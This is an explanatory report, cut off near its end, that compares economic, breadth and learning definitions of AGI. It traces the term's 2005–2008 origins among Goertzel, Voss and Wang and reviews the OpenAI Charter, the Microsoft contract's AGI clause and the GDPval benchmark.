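# What counts as human-level AGI: broad knowledge or human-like learning from little experience

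## What are people disagreeing about when they dispute whether AGI exists?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, as opposed to narrow AI, such as a program that can only translate text or play Go. The term came into common use in the early 2000s, but researchers still have no agreed test for it. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, lists some of the disputed points: whether AGI needs a body, whether it must learn from as little experience as a person does, and whether the ability to replace workers is the right criterion. People who argue about whether AGI exists are therefore often disagreeing about what the term means as well as what machines can do. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied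 within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts.

### An exchange about o3

Marcus had recorded a more informative exchange in his newsletter in early 2025, when OpenAI's large language model o3 was in the news. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further on particular tasks. In December 2024, o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019. The best earlier AI score was 55.5%. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough", according to *How should we test AI for human-level intelligence?* (Jones, 2025) in Nature.

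He did not call it AGI. His practical rule was that AGI is here once it is no longer easy to find problems that ordinary people can solve without training and AI models cannot. In early 2025 such problems were still easy to find. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped coin the term, answered that he had said the same inside the company for at least ten years, provided the problems were cognitive. He thought AI might reach that point in the coming years. Ben Goertzel, who also helped coin the term, agreed that nobody had built AGI but described the target differently. He wrote that the researchers who put the term into circulation between 2005 and 2008 had meant a range of knowledge and capability like a typical person's, plus a human-like ability to generalise from experience to very different situations. He judged o3's range to be far above people's in some ways and far below it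 in others, and said that no LLM-centred system he had seen came "remotely close" to generalising as people do.

All of them, including Marcus, gave the same verdict, but for different reasons. Chollet's rule sets a point at which an observer can stop looking for counterexamples, but it doesn't explain why they ran out. They might run out because a machine has an enormous stock of skills, or because it has few skills but a great talent for learning new ones. Goertzel would accept only a machine that had both the range and the talent. This difference had no consequences while AI was failing easy problems, but the group would disagree about a system that passed Chollet's test through its stock of skills alone.

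### The vocabulary of learning

Goertzel's phrase about "very different situations" depends on a few technical terms. Developers train a model on examples, and the *training distribution* is the range of cases those examples came from and how often each kind occurs. *Generalisation* is good performance in situations that differ from the training ones, and it comes in degrees. Suppose a program has learned from 1,000 labelled photographs of bananas. Another photograph of a banana would differ from those only in detail, but a cartoon banana is a different kind of image, which makes it *out of distribution*. Whether the program would recognise the cartoon is one of the test questions in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

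People handle the cartoon easily, and the standard explanation is *abstraction*. Their concept of a banana leaves out the details of the particular bananas they have seen, so it also applies to a drawing. ARC-AGI puzzles require abstraction too. The solver sees a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. PsyPost's *AI reaches human level performance on general intelligence test* gives a plain-English version of one such rule, in which a shape with a line sticking out of it moves to the end of the line and covers whatever it overlaps there. Memorising the example grids would not help someone solve the next one.

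*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. A *prior* is whatever the system has already learned or has built in before it meets the task. The two have to be considered together, because a strong prior makes any learner look efficient. A fluent Spanish speaker picks up Portuguese fast, and somebody who didn't know about the Spanish would overrate that person's gift for languages. Similarly, an LLM that solves a "new" puzzle after two examples may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

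### Three definitions

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) plots prominent definitions of AGI on two axes. One axis runs from systems that can do tasks as delivered to systems that can learn to do them. The other is the scope of the tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The definitions fall into three clusters that closely match this report's economic, breadth and learning definitions.

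Under the **economic definition**, a system is AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The best-known version is in OpenAI's charter, which Marcus quotes in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because wages, jobs and growth depend on what machines get done, and because an employer can observe whether the work is good without any theory of intelligence. But it is vague about which tasks qualify and how many make up "most", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. The same review describes a similar definition, common in surveys of experts, that counts occupations instead of economic value. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as systems that can carry out most human professions at least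 as well as a typical person.

Under the **breadth definition**, a system is AGI if its knowledge and abilities cover the range that a person's do, at a human level. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg briefly described AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, possibly more. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a large collection of tasks that each test a specific cognitive ability, with a well-educated adult as the standard. It excludes physical skills. It also excludes specialised professional know-how, because its subject is "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so a system could pass without being able to run a tax practice. The argument for this approach is that humans are the one example of general intelligence that everybody has in mind, so it is natural to base a checklist on the human range.

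On the **learning definition**, a system is AGI if it can acquire any skill a person can, from about as little experience. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* similarly says an AI must use a very small amount of information to adapt to highly novel situations. Chollet's term for this is "skill-acquisition efficiency". The reasoning is that developers can train a system to do almost any task well if they have enough data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

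### Two invented systems

Suppose a company builds a system called Drill. It has mastered 1,000 tasks, because its makers trained it on millions of examples of each, and it does all of them as well as a competent professional. Give it task 1,001 and it fails, and it will keep failing until somebody collects another few million examples. A rival company builds Novice, which knows 50 tasks. Show Novice any other task that a person could learn and it has the skill by the end of the afternoon, after about as many examples and attempts as a person would need. (That last condition matters. A machine that ran ten million simulated attempts between lunch and dinner would be fast, but its sample efficiency would be dreadful.)

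| | Drill | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Economic definition | AGI, if the 1,000 tasks make up most paid work | Not AGI today: it does too little of the work |
| Breadth definition | AGI, if the 1,000 tasks span a person's range | Not AGI today: most of the range is missing |
| Learning definition | Not AGI | AGI |

The answers in the economic row are less certain than they look. Marcus objects that one could replace every job with its own separate narrow program, which would transform the economy without producing anything general, and Drill is roughly that collection of programs combined into one system. Drill would also stop qualifying as the work changed, unless its makers kept training it. Novice would need 950 afternoons to learn the rest of what Drill can do. That is a little over two and a half years for one copy, and much less for a firm that could run many copies and pool what they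 learned. Whether Novice "can do" most paid work depends on whether "can" includes "could, given a short apprenticeship".

Something similar happens in the breadth row, because learning new things is one of the things people do. A checklist that included learning and gave it weight would exclude Drill. *A Definition of AGI* partly does this, since its tests cover long-term memory storage, where the models assessed were badly deficient. The breadth and learning definitions therefore overlap, and whoever writes the checklist decides how much. Goertzel's definition requires both breadth and learning, so it excludes Drill permanently and Novice for now.

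The learning row depends on what counts as learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) asks whether learning includes prompting a model, training it further on a narrow task, or retraining it from scratch. If retraining counts, Drill can learn task 1,001, and only the requirement to learn "from about as little experience" rules it out. The paper also warns that a system with broad enough training could appear to be learning when it was drawing on things it had already seen.

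Real systems do not fit neatly into the two types. MuZero, a DeepMind program, comes close to Drill. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, it can play 57 Atari video games but could not play a 58th. An LLM is harder to place because it can pick up a task from instructions and examples in its current input, with no lasting change to the model. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema article by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argues that this extends a model's range from the tasks in its training text to any task a user can describe. How far this makes an LLM like Novice is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on how anyone defines AGI.

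### One model, several verdicts

When o3 became available to the public in April 2025, people disagreed about whether it was AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen declared it "AGI, seriously". Marcus, whose preferred label for LLMs that year was "broad, shallow intelligence", replied in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* that Cowen had engaged with none of the existing definitions, and cited a test in which o3 got only about 87% of a set of integer additions right. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, said that "given the definitional problems" he did not know, and suggested "Jagged AGI" for a system that is superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others (quoted in Willison 2025). The 87% figure had to matter to Marcus because his definition asks for reliability comparable to a human's, but Cowen could have accepted it and still called o3 AGI. People who use different definitions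 disagree about which facts are relevant, and this is a large part of why a new test result seldom ends the argument.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several types of definition. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the checklist and learning approaches, and it could not be judged under the economic one without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. The individual verdicts are provisional because he did all the scoring himself, on sources from 2024 and 2025. His conclusion, which doesn't depend on those verdicts, is that the leading definitions are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one.

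The dispute is more than verbal because laboratories and funders use "AGI" to name what they are trying to build. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared term hides disagreement about goals. A team that wants a system with broad knowledge will spend its money on data for more tasks, while a team that wants a system that learns from little experience will look for better ways to learn.

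### How high the bar is

Two people can share a definition of AGI and still disagree about whether it exists, because "human level" leaves open which human. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that people's abilities vary widely and that it matters whether a machine has to match people or exceed them. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg separates "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. DeepMind researchers have proposed a finer scale, summarised in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, that compares systems with skilled adults. "Competent AGI" beats the 50th percentile, "expert AGI" beats the 90th, and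 superintelligent AI beats everyone. Marcus thinks the lower thresholds are too generous, and complained in *No Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that beating an ordinary person had never been the whole ambition.

Any of the three definitions can set a high or low bar. A learning definition can require the pace of an average adult or of a prodigy, and an economic one can require the output of a typical employee or of the best in the trade. Agüera y Arcas similarly tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were barely articulate but, in his view, general. Any single bar is also hard to apply to a system with very uneven abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI will probably continue to combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one field, so no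 single scale captures it.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, still measure machines against people. In place of AGI, they propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill in where humans are incapable. But they deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that people are specialists in what evolution required of them and can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, the best chess player in history by human standards, plays poorly compared with a modern chess program. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, replies that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data. That is a fair objection to the word "general", but it barely affects the three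 definitions, which require only what people can in fact do or learn.

### Whether a machine has to be conscious

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" are thinking of superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. None of the three definitions requires consciousness. Each concerns what a system does or how it learns, so a machine could in principle meet all three without experiencing anything. Consciousness would not be enough either, since a dog very probably has experiences but meets none of the definitions. Goldfeder and colleagues mention the view that a system without subjective experience only simulates intelligence, but they set it aside because it offers no falsifiable test. Someone who holds that view can deny that AGI exists however well machines score on tests of work, breadth or learning.

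## What did the researchers who popularised the term between 2005 and 2008 mean by it?

Goertzel wrote in 2025 that the term's early users had meant a person-like range of knowledge plus a human-like ability to generalise. He was recalling discussions from about twenty years earlier, but his recollection can be checked against the definitions he and his colleagues published at the time. They agreed closely that an AGI must be able to learn new kinds of things. They did not agree that it needs a person's range of knowledge, and some deliberately avoided using people as the standard.

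### How the name arose

The earliest known use of the phrase is from outside this group, in a 1997 paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed technique of building products molecule by molecule with microscopic machines. He feared that self-replicating or fully automated factories would let a state multiply its weapons so quickly that its rivals would be tempted to strike first. He thought people limited the scale of both war and industry because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight, and that machines able to replace them would remove that limit.

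He therefore defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" largely by the human work it could replace. Such a system would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The system did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. His definition is very close to the economic one that OpenAI put in its charter much later.

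The people who spread the term came up with it independently of Gubrud. As Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 with the working title "Real AI". He thought the title would cause too much controversy and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that phrase implied that everybody else's programs were weak, and philosophers already used it in debating whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

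Sources disagree about when Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* came out. Goertzel says 2005. Pei Wang, who wrote one of its chapters, says 2006 in *Artificial General Intelligence — A gentle introduction*, a web page he has maintained since 2007. The book's copyright page and East Carolina University's library catalogue both give 2007. The book cannot have appeared in 2005, because its Library of Congress control number begins with 2006, the year the library assigned it. Copies may have gone on sale late in 2006, which would explain Wang's date, but 2007 is the date to cite.

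Some of the text is several years older than that. Voss (2002) put his chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence*, online in August 2002, when the book's planned title was "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". The book's definitions go back to the early 2000s, about a decade before the progress in deep learning that Wang dates from 2012.

The organised community came later. On 20 and 21 May 2006, Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, held a free workshop in Bethesda, which they paid for themselves. About 40 researchers came. Goertzel told Muehlhauser in an interview that one of his main aims was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He also said the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had similar ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. The proceedings, Goertzel and Wang's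 *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in 2007. The first full conference, AGI-08, met at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. In *Artificial general intelligence, 2008*, Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008) described the conference's subject as the attempt to study and reproduce intelligence as a whole, independently of any one domain.

The organisers did not favour any one way of building AGI. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to a particular method, and that he wanted to separate the two. This made it easy for people to join, and those who did had different goals as well as different methods.

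### What they were reacting against

Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, called most of the existing field "narrow AI", meaning programs that play chess, diagnose diseases, drive cars or prove theorems. They objected to the assumption that solving such problems one at a time would eventually produce a mind, though they did not think the programs themselves were bad. They argued that the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it into a larger system.

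Voss explained that the field had gone this way because making a system flexible makes it harder to do well in any one domain, so a team that needs a result in one domain has little reason to try. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He wrote that, other things being equal, it would not have won if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and make medical diagnoses.

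The group's verdicts on older and more ambitious projects further clarify what they meant by "general". One of these projects, a program from around 1960 called the General Problem Solver, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each of them. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which every letter stands for a digit. Despite the program's name, Pennachin and Goertzel denied that it solved general problems, because "there is no learning involved".

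Cyc failed for a related reason. Since the mid-1980s, Doug Lenat's team had been typing common-sense knowledge into a database as logical statements, and expected to enter at least a million facts. Pennachin and Goertzel thought the database might one day be useful to a mature AGI, but that it "just scratches the surface" of the changing knowledge a mind needs. Voss was harsher about such projects, and argued that if AGI is possible, much of the work of filling databases by hand is wasted, because an AGI could acquire the knowledge itself and keep it up to date.

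So broad knowledge did not impress these researchers if people had put it into the system. That objection doesn't apply directly to LLMs, since nobody types in what they know. But Voss also complained that many systems do all their learning in one batch and cannot adapt beyond their training set unless somebody retrains them. This fits LLMs better, because their lasting knowledge comes from roughly that kind of training, although in-context learning lets them adapt in a way Voss was not considering.

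### The definitions they wrote down

In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term". Loosely speaking, they said, AGI systems have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". They can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve "new problems that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". The last requirement rules out the invented system Drill, even though it has mastered 1,000 tasks.

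Pennachin and Goertzel were more specific in the opening chapter. After a survey of psychological theories they listed five abilities that a machine should have if it is to resemble human general intelligence, even roughly:

- It can solve problems without being restricted to a domain, "in the same sense that a human can".
- It is probably more efficient in some domains and contexts than in others.
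- It can use its general and specialised abilities together.
- It can learn from its environment, from teachers and from other intelligent systems.
- It gets better at novel types of problem as it gains experience with them.

They added that the learning has to be autonomous and incremental, with new skills building on old ones. They also expected an AGI to control itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings" and weaknesses. None of the three definitions now in use requires such an inner life, and Goertzel left it out of his 2025 summary.

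Voss defined general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", at least in principle. The sign of it was being able to acquire, improve and apply knowledge and skills, not "having a lot of" them. He required the learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. An autonomous system learns from what it senses and from its own experiments as well as from instruction. It needs goals to decide what is worth learning, because the world supplies far more detail than any system can process. Being adaptive included acquiring "totally novel abilities" as well as adjusting to gradual change. Voss expected large savings in programming if machines could learn their jobs, but he treated this as a benefit of AGI, not part of its definition.

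Voss described generality as a continuum from built-in responses, through animals such as dogs, to people, and he did not require human-level ability in any area. On this view, a machine that could learn as well as a dog would have some general intelligence, even though it could not do an office job or pass an exam. His own project aimed at roughly animal-level ability and left language, logic and abstract thought for later.

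In the most exact definition, from Wang's chapter, intelligence is a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has too little knowledge and too few resources for its tasks. Adapting means learning from experience, on the working assumption that the future will resemble the past. This insufficiency of knowledge and resources has three parts. The system is finite, so its processing capacity is fixed. It works in real time, so every task has a time requirement. It is open, so it may receive any task or information its input language can express, including information that contradicts its existing beliefs.

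The two halves of the definition depend on each other, because a system with enough knowledge and computing power would never need to adapt, and one without them would keep failing unless it did. Wang gave the examples of a system that runs out of memory, receives a task while it is busy, or is asked a question that its knowledge can't answer with certainty. An ordinary program crashes in these situations, refuses the task or waits for a person to step in, while an intelligent one, by his definition, treats them as normal. He offered this only as a "working definition", concrete enough to build towards, and said that such definitions are better or worse rather than right or wrong.

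In their introduction to the 2006 workshop volume, Wang and Goertzel put it more briefly, in words Wang still quotes on his web page. They meant that an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not that it can solve every kind of problem. Their *Introduction* to a 2012 collection still emphasises learning and includes the ability to generalise broadly to "fundamentally new areas".

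| | Breadth | Learning | Autonomy | Limited resources | Usefulness in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Required: general knowledge, for use almost anywhere a person is needed | Must acquire knowledge | Not in the definition | No limit set | Required |
| Voss, 2002 | Must be able to acquire it, need not have it | Required, and central | Required of the learning | Must select from too much data | A benefit only |
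| Pennachin and Goertzel, 2007 | A variety of problems and contexts | Required, including new problems | Required, with self-understanding | A separate quality, "efficient intelligence" | Not required |
| Wang, 2007 | Open to any task it can represent | Required, as adaptation | Implied: copes without human help | Required, and central | Not required |
| Wang and Goertzel's workshop formula, 2007 | Potential in any domain | Required, "given proper experience" | Not in the formula | Not in the formula | Not required |

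The learning column is the only one with a requirement in every row. Unlike the modern learning definition, though, none of these definitions specifies how much experience the system may use. "Proper experience" could mean three examples or three billion. Voss came nearest to a limit when he rejected methods modelled on evolution, partly because they need more data or trials than everyday problems provide. Wang's limits on time and processing would also make it hard to learn from huge numbers of examples, but they restrict computation, not the number of examples. Requiring a machine to learn from about as little experience as a person is in the spirit of these texts, but it is stricter than their wording.

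### A disagreement about unlimited computing power

One design in the book divided the contributors sharply. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that pursues a goal as well as any agent could, provided that it has infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. (Hutter later worked with Legg on a formal measure of intelligence.) A more modest version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t*. Pennachin and Goertzel described a simple system that works in a similar way:

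1. It records its internal state and everything it has sensed so far.
2. It searches through all the programs below the length limit for the one with the highest expected score on its goal, given the record.
3. It runs that program.

Hutter proved that AIXItl does as well as any other program within its limits, apart from some constant factors. Those factors include the computation needed to try all the other programs, and they can be impractically large. There are more than 10<sup>30</sup> different strings of just 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text.

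Pennachin and Goertzel had earlier defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", which would make AIXI and AIXItl the most intelligent programs in the book. Under Wang's definition they have no intelligence at all, because he thinks intelligence is needed when computing power is limited, and AIXI never faces that limit. Pennachin and Goertzel found his verdict unintuitive, since AIXI can solve any problem at least as well as any finite system can.

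The two editors addressed this by introducing a second quantity, "efficient intelligence", which is the ability to achieve intelligence with severely limited resources. In their imagined IQ test for computers, a program that scores 500 while running on 5,000 machines is more intelligent than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but less efficient. Simply dividing score by number of machines gives 0.1 points per machine for the first program and 100 for the second. This separates how well a system performs from the resources it uses. Chollet's "skill-acquisition efficiency" later made a similar separation, with experience counted among the resources. In 2007, however, the two editors treated efficiency as an additional virtue, while Wang treated it as intelligence itself.

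They also disagreed about whether a definition should consider a system's internals. Pennachin and Goertzel held that intelligence is "about what, not how", although they allowed that only certain internal structures might be capable of it. They noted that Wang's definition does take internals into account. If someone today says that an LLM gets the right answers in the wrong way, Wang could accept that view much more easily than his editors could.

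### Five ways to resemble a mind

Wang tried to bring some order to this at AGI-08, in a paper called *What Do You Mean by "AI"?*. Everybody in the field takes human intelligence as the model, he argued, but people copy it at different levels of description. Wang's web page sets out the five levels with updated examples:

- **Structure.** The machine should work like a brain, so builders simulate the brain as faithfully as they can. They may end up copying biological details that don't matter.
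- **Behaviour.** The machine should act like a person, as in the Turing test, where a program tries to pass for human in a text conversation. Wang now puts ChatGPT here. The risk is that the machine has to imitate human quirks that have nothing to do with intelligence.
- **Capability.** The machine should solve practical problems that only people could solve before, as AlphaGo did at the board game Go. Wang's objection is that no particular problem defines intelligence, and that a solution built for one problem is seldom flexible.
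- **Function.** The machine should have the same mental functions as a person, such as memory, reasoning, perception and learning. In practice it is hard to make the separate functions work together.
- **Principle.** The machine should follow the general principle that makes human thinking rational. AIXI and Wang's own system, NARS, are his examples. A single principle may not explain everything that minds do.

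Wang claims that these are different goals, and that the best way to reach one is usually a poor way to reach another. The modern definitions can be sorted in roughly the same way. The economic definition is about capability. The breadth definition, a checklist of cognitive abilities, is mostly about function. The learning definition is closest to principle, because it is based on one property, with particular skills as its results. If Wang is right, a laboratory should not expect to meet all three definitions by aiming at one.

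### Why "human-level" stayed undefined

In the mid-2000s, "human-level" was a respectable alternative to the name "AGI". *AI Magazine* devoted a 2006 special issue (Vol. 27, No. 2) to achieving "human-level intelligence", and a year earlier the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had proposed testing for human-level AI by whether machines could do the jobs people are paid for. Goertzel and Pennachin welcomed this interest but argued in their preface that "Artificial General Intelligence" was the more sensible name. They reasoned that people are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so it is hard to say what "human-level" would mean for a system that isn't built like a human and has different strengths and weaknesses. Nearly the same difficulty is now raised about "jagged" LLMs.

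They didn't regard people as fully general either. In the opening chapter Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that "human intelligence is not all that general", because so much of it serves vision, movement and social life. Most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract, for example, but become much more accurate when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. Outside these specialities, people rely on slow and cumbersome tools such as mathematics. In 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues gave this as a reason to abandon the term AGI. The people who introduced the term had already accepted the point but kept the term, reasoning that some systems are still more general than others.

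Goertzel was not consistent about the human standard. His list of abilities includes problem-solving "in the same sense that a human can". In the preface to the workshop volume, he and Wang described its topic as "broad, deep, human-style general intelligence" and said that nobody had yet built a program whose general intelligence was "(even roughly) human-level". When Goertzel explains where the name came from, he says the first book was about AI with "broad capabilities at the human level and beyond". So the person-like range in his 2025 account has a basis in what he wrote at the time. That range is harder to find in Voss, who was content to begin with animals, or in Wang, whose definition sets no level of performance.

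Whether Novice, the invented system that knows little but learns quickly, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Goertzel's recent formula excludes it until it has acquired the required range. Voss would have accepted it from the start, provided it could direct its own learning. It would also meet the workshop formula, which requires only potential. It would probably meet even the 2007 preface's definition if it had the required self-control and self-understanding, since its 50 tasks can easily include "a variety" of complex problems. Judging by the texts, Goertzel is right about generalisation but has made range a firmer requirement than the group as a whole ever did.

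### What early usage can settle

The documents are good evidence of what AGI originally meant. Gubrud used the term for a machine that could replace workers, but the group that spread it did not. Anyone who claims that it originally meant a machine with a great deal of knowledge has to explain why Voss said the opposite and why Cyc did not count as AGI.

These researchers' early writings are much weaker evidence of what the term means now than of what they meant by it. Gubrud used it first, Legg suggested it independently, and Goertzel made it popular. If the first user had authority over the meaning, the economic definition would have the best claim, but hardly anyone in the dispute argues for it on those grounds. Legg and Goertzel don't quite agree either, since Legg describes AGI by what people can typically do and says less about how a machine acquires those abilities. The two editors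 claimed no authority over the meaning and asked their contributors only to be clear about what they meant by intelligence. They wrote that the right notion for AGI work was "still being discovered".

Usage has also changed since then. Wang lists four readings of "general" on his web page. A general system could be one that solves all problems, one that solves all the problems humans can solve, one that solves all the problems a computer could in principle solve, or one that can *try* any problem it can represent. Critics of the field sometimes assume the first reading, which Wang says no AGI researcher has proposed, and his own work uses the last. He calls the human-solvable reading "intuitive and widely accepted" and connects it with the view that LLMs are the right path, although he reports the objection that it is centred on people and on behaviour. That reading is a legitimate use of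 the word in 2026. Wang also says that because there is no consensus, claims that AGI has been achieved are "only personal opinions".

The early definitions have some bearing on claims that rely on them. If a company says it has reached the goal that AGI researchers set themselves in the 2000s, it has to show that its system can learn to solve kinds of problems that were new to the system when it was built. High scores on tasks that the developers trained it for would not be enough. But the early definitions include no test for this, and they leave open how different a problem must be to count as new and how many examples the system may see before it has to succeed.

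## Is it enough that a system can do most economically valuable work?

Nils Nilsson proposed an early form of the economic definition in 2005. He suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", under which AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). He wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably.

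The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) called doing most economically valuable work an "even more demanding" test than requiring a robot to enrol at a university, attend classes and earn a degree. That seems right, since a degree qualifies its holder for only a few jobs.

Nilsson argued for general-purpose, "educable" systems that start with a modest set of built-in abilities and that people could then teach to do any of thousands of jobs. He did not want people to pass his test by writing a separate program for each job. But the test counts only jobs, so a thousand separate programs would score the same as one system that had learned all thousand jobs.

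### The Charter's wording

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test in that the systems have to outperform people, not just do an acceptable job, but looser in that "most" allows for a lot of work that machines can't do. The Charter does not specify whether to measure that work by hours, wages or number of occupations. "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that does excellent work only while a person directs and checks it.

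The Charter makes no exception for physical work, but later paraphrases often do. Fortune (2025), for example, gives OpenAI's definition as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. Under that version, the machine only has to match people, and roofing, cooking and most of nursing don't count.

### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology, which were to lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it repeats the Charter's definition almost word for word, but refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the Charter has "systems". The singular may be an accident of drafting. Taken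 literally, though, it rules out Marcus's example of an economy in which a separate narrow program does each job, because no single program would meet the contract's definition. The whole collection might still meet the Charter's.

Neither wording is precise enough to be much use to a lawyer. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about a more concrete threshold. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Profit is a poor guide to general intelligence because it also depends on competition. A company with a narrow product and no serious competitors could earn that much, and a company whose AGI had five equally good rivals might earn very little.

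Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune. On 28 October, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). The companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last until AGI, but its rights to use OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032 and included models built after AGI.

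The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect. He is very probably right about the payments and the exclusivity, but the announcement doesn't cover access to research methods, and the companies published only a summary of the new terms.

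That spring OpenAI also published a set of principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less concerned with a future AGI than the Charter was. Over seven years the two companies had relied on OpenAI's own declaration, a profit figure and a panel of experts, and they ended up using calendar dates.

### Measuring competence at work

Researchers can measure how well a system does particular pieces of paid work, which is narrower than the Charter's definition. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's own *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Its tasks are based on the representative work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and 220 of the tasks are public. A typical task is to produce a finished product, such as a legal brief or a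 spreadsheet. Graders from the same occupation compare the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons. Winning or tying about half would put it roughly level with the professionals, so Patwardhan and colleagues described the best models as "approaching" experts. They found that performance was improving roughly linearly. They also considered how much time and money models could save when a person oversees them. Those savings matter to an employer, but a model working under oversight falls short of the Charter's "highly autonomous".

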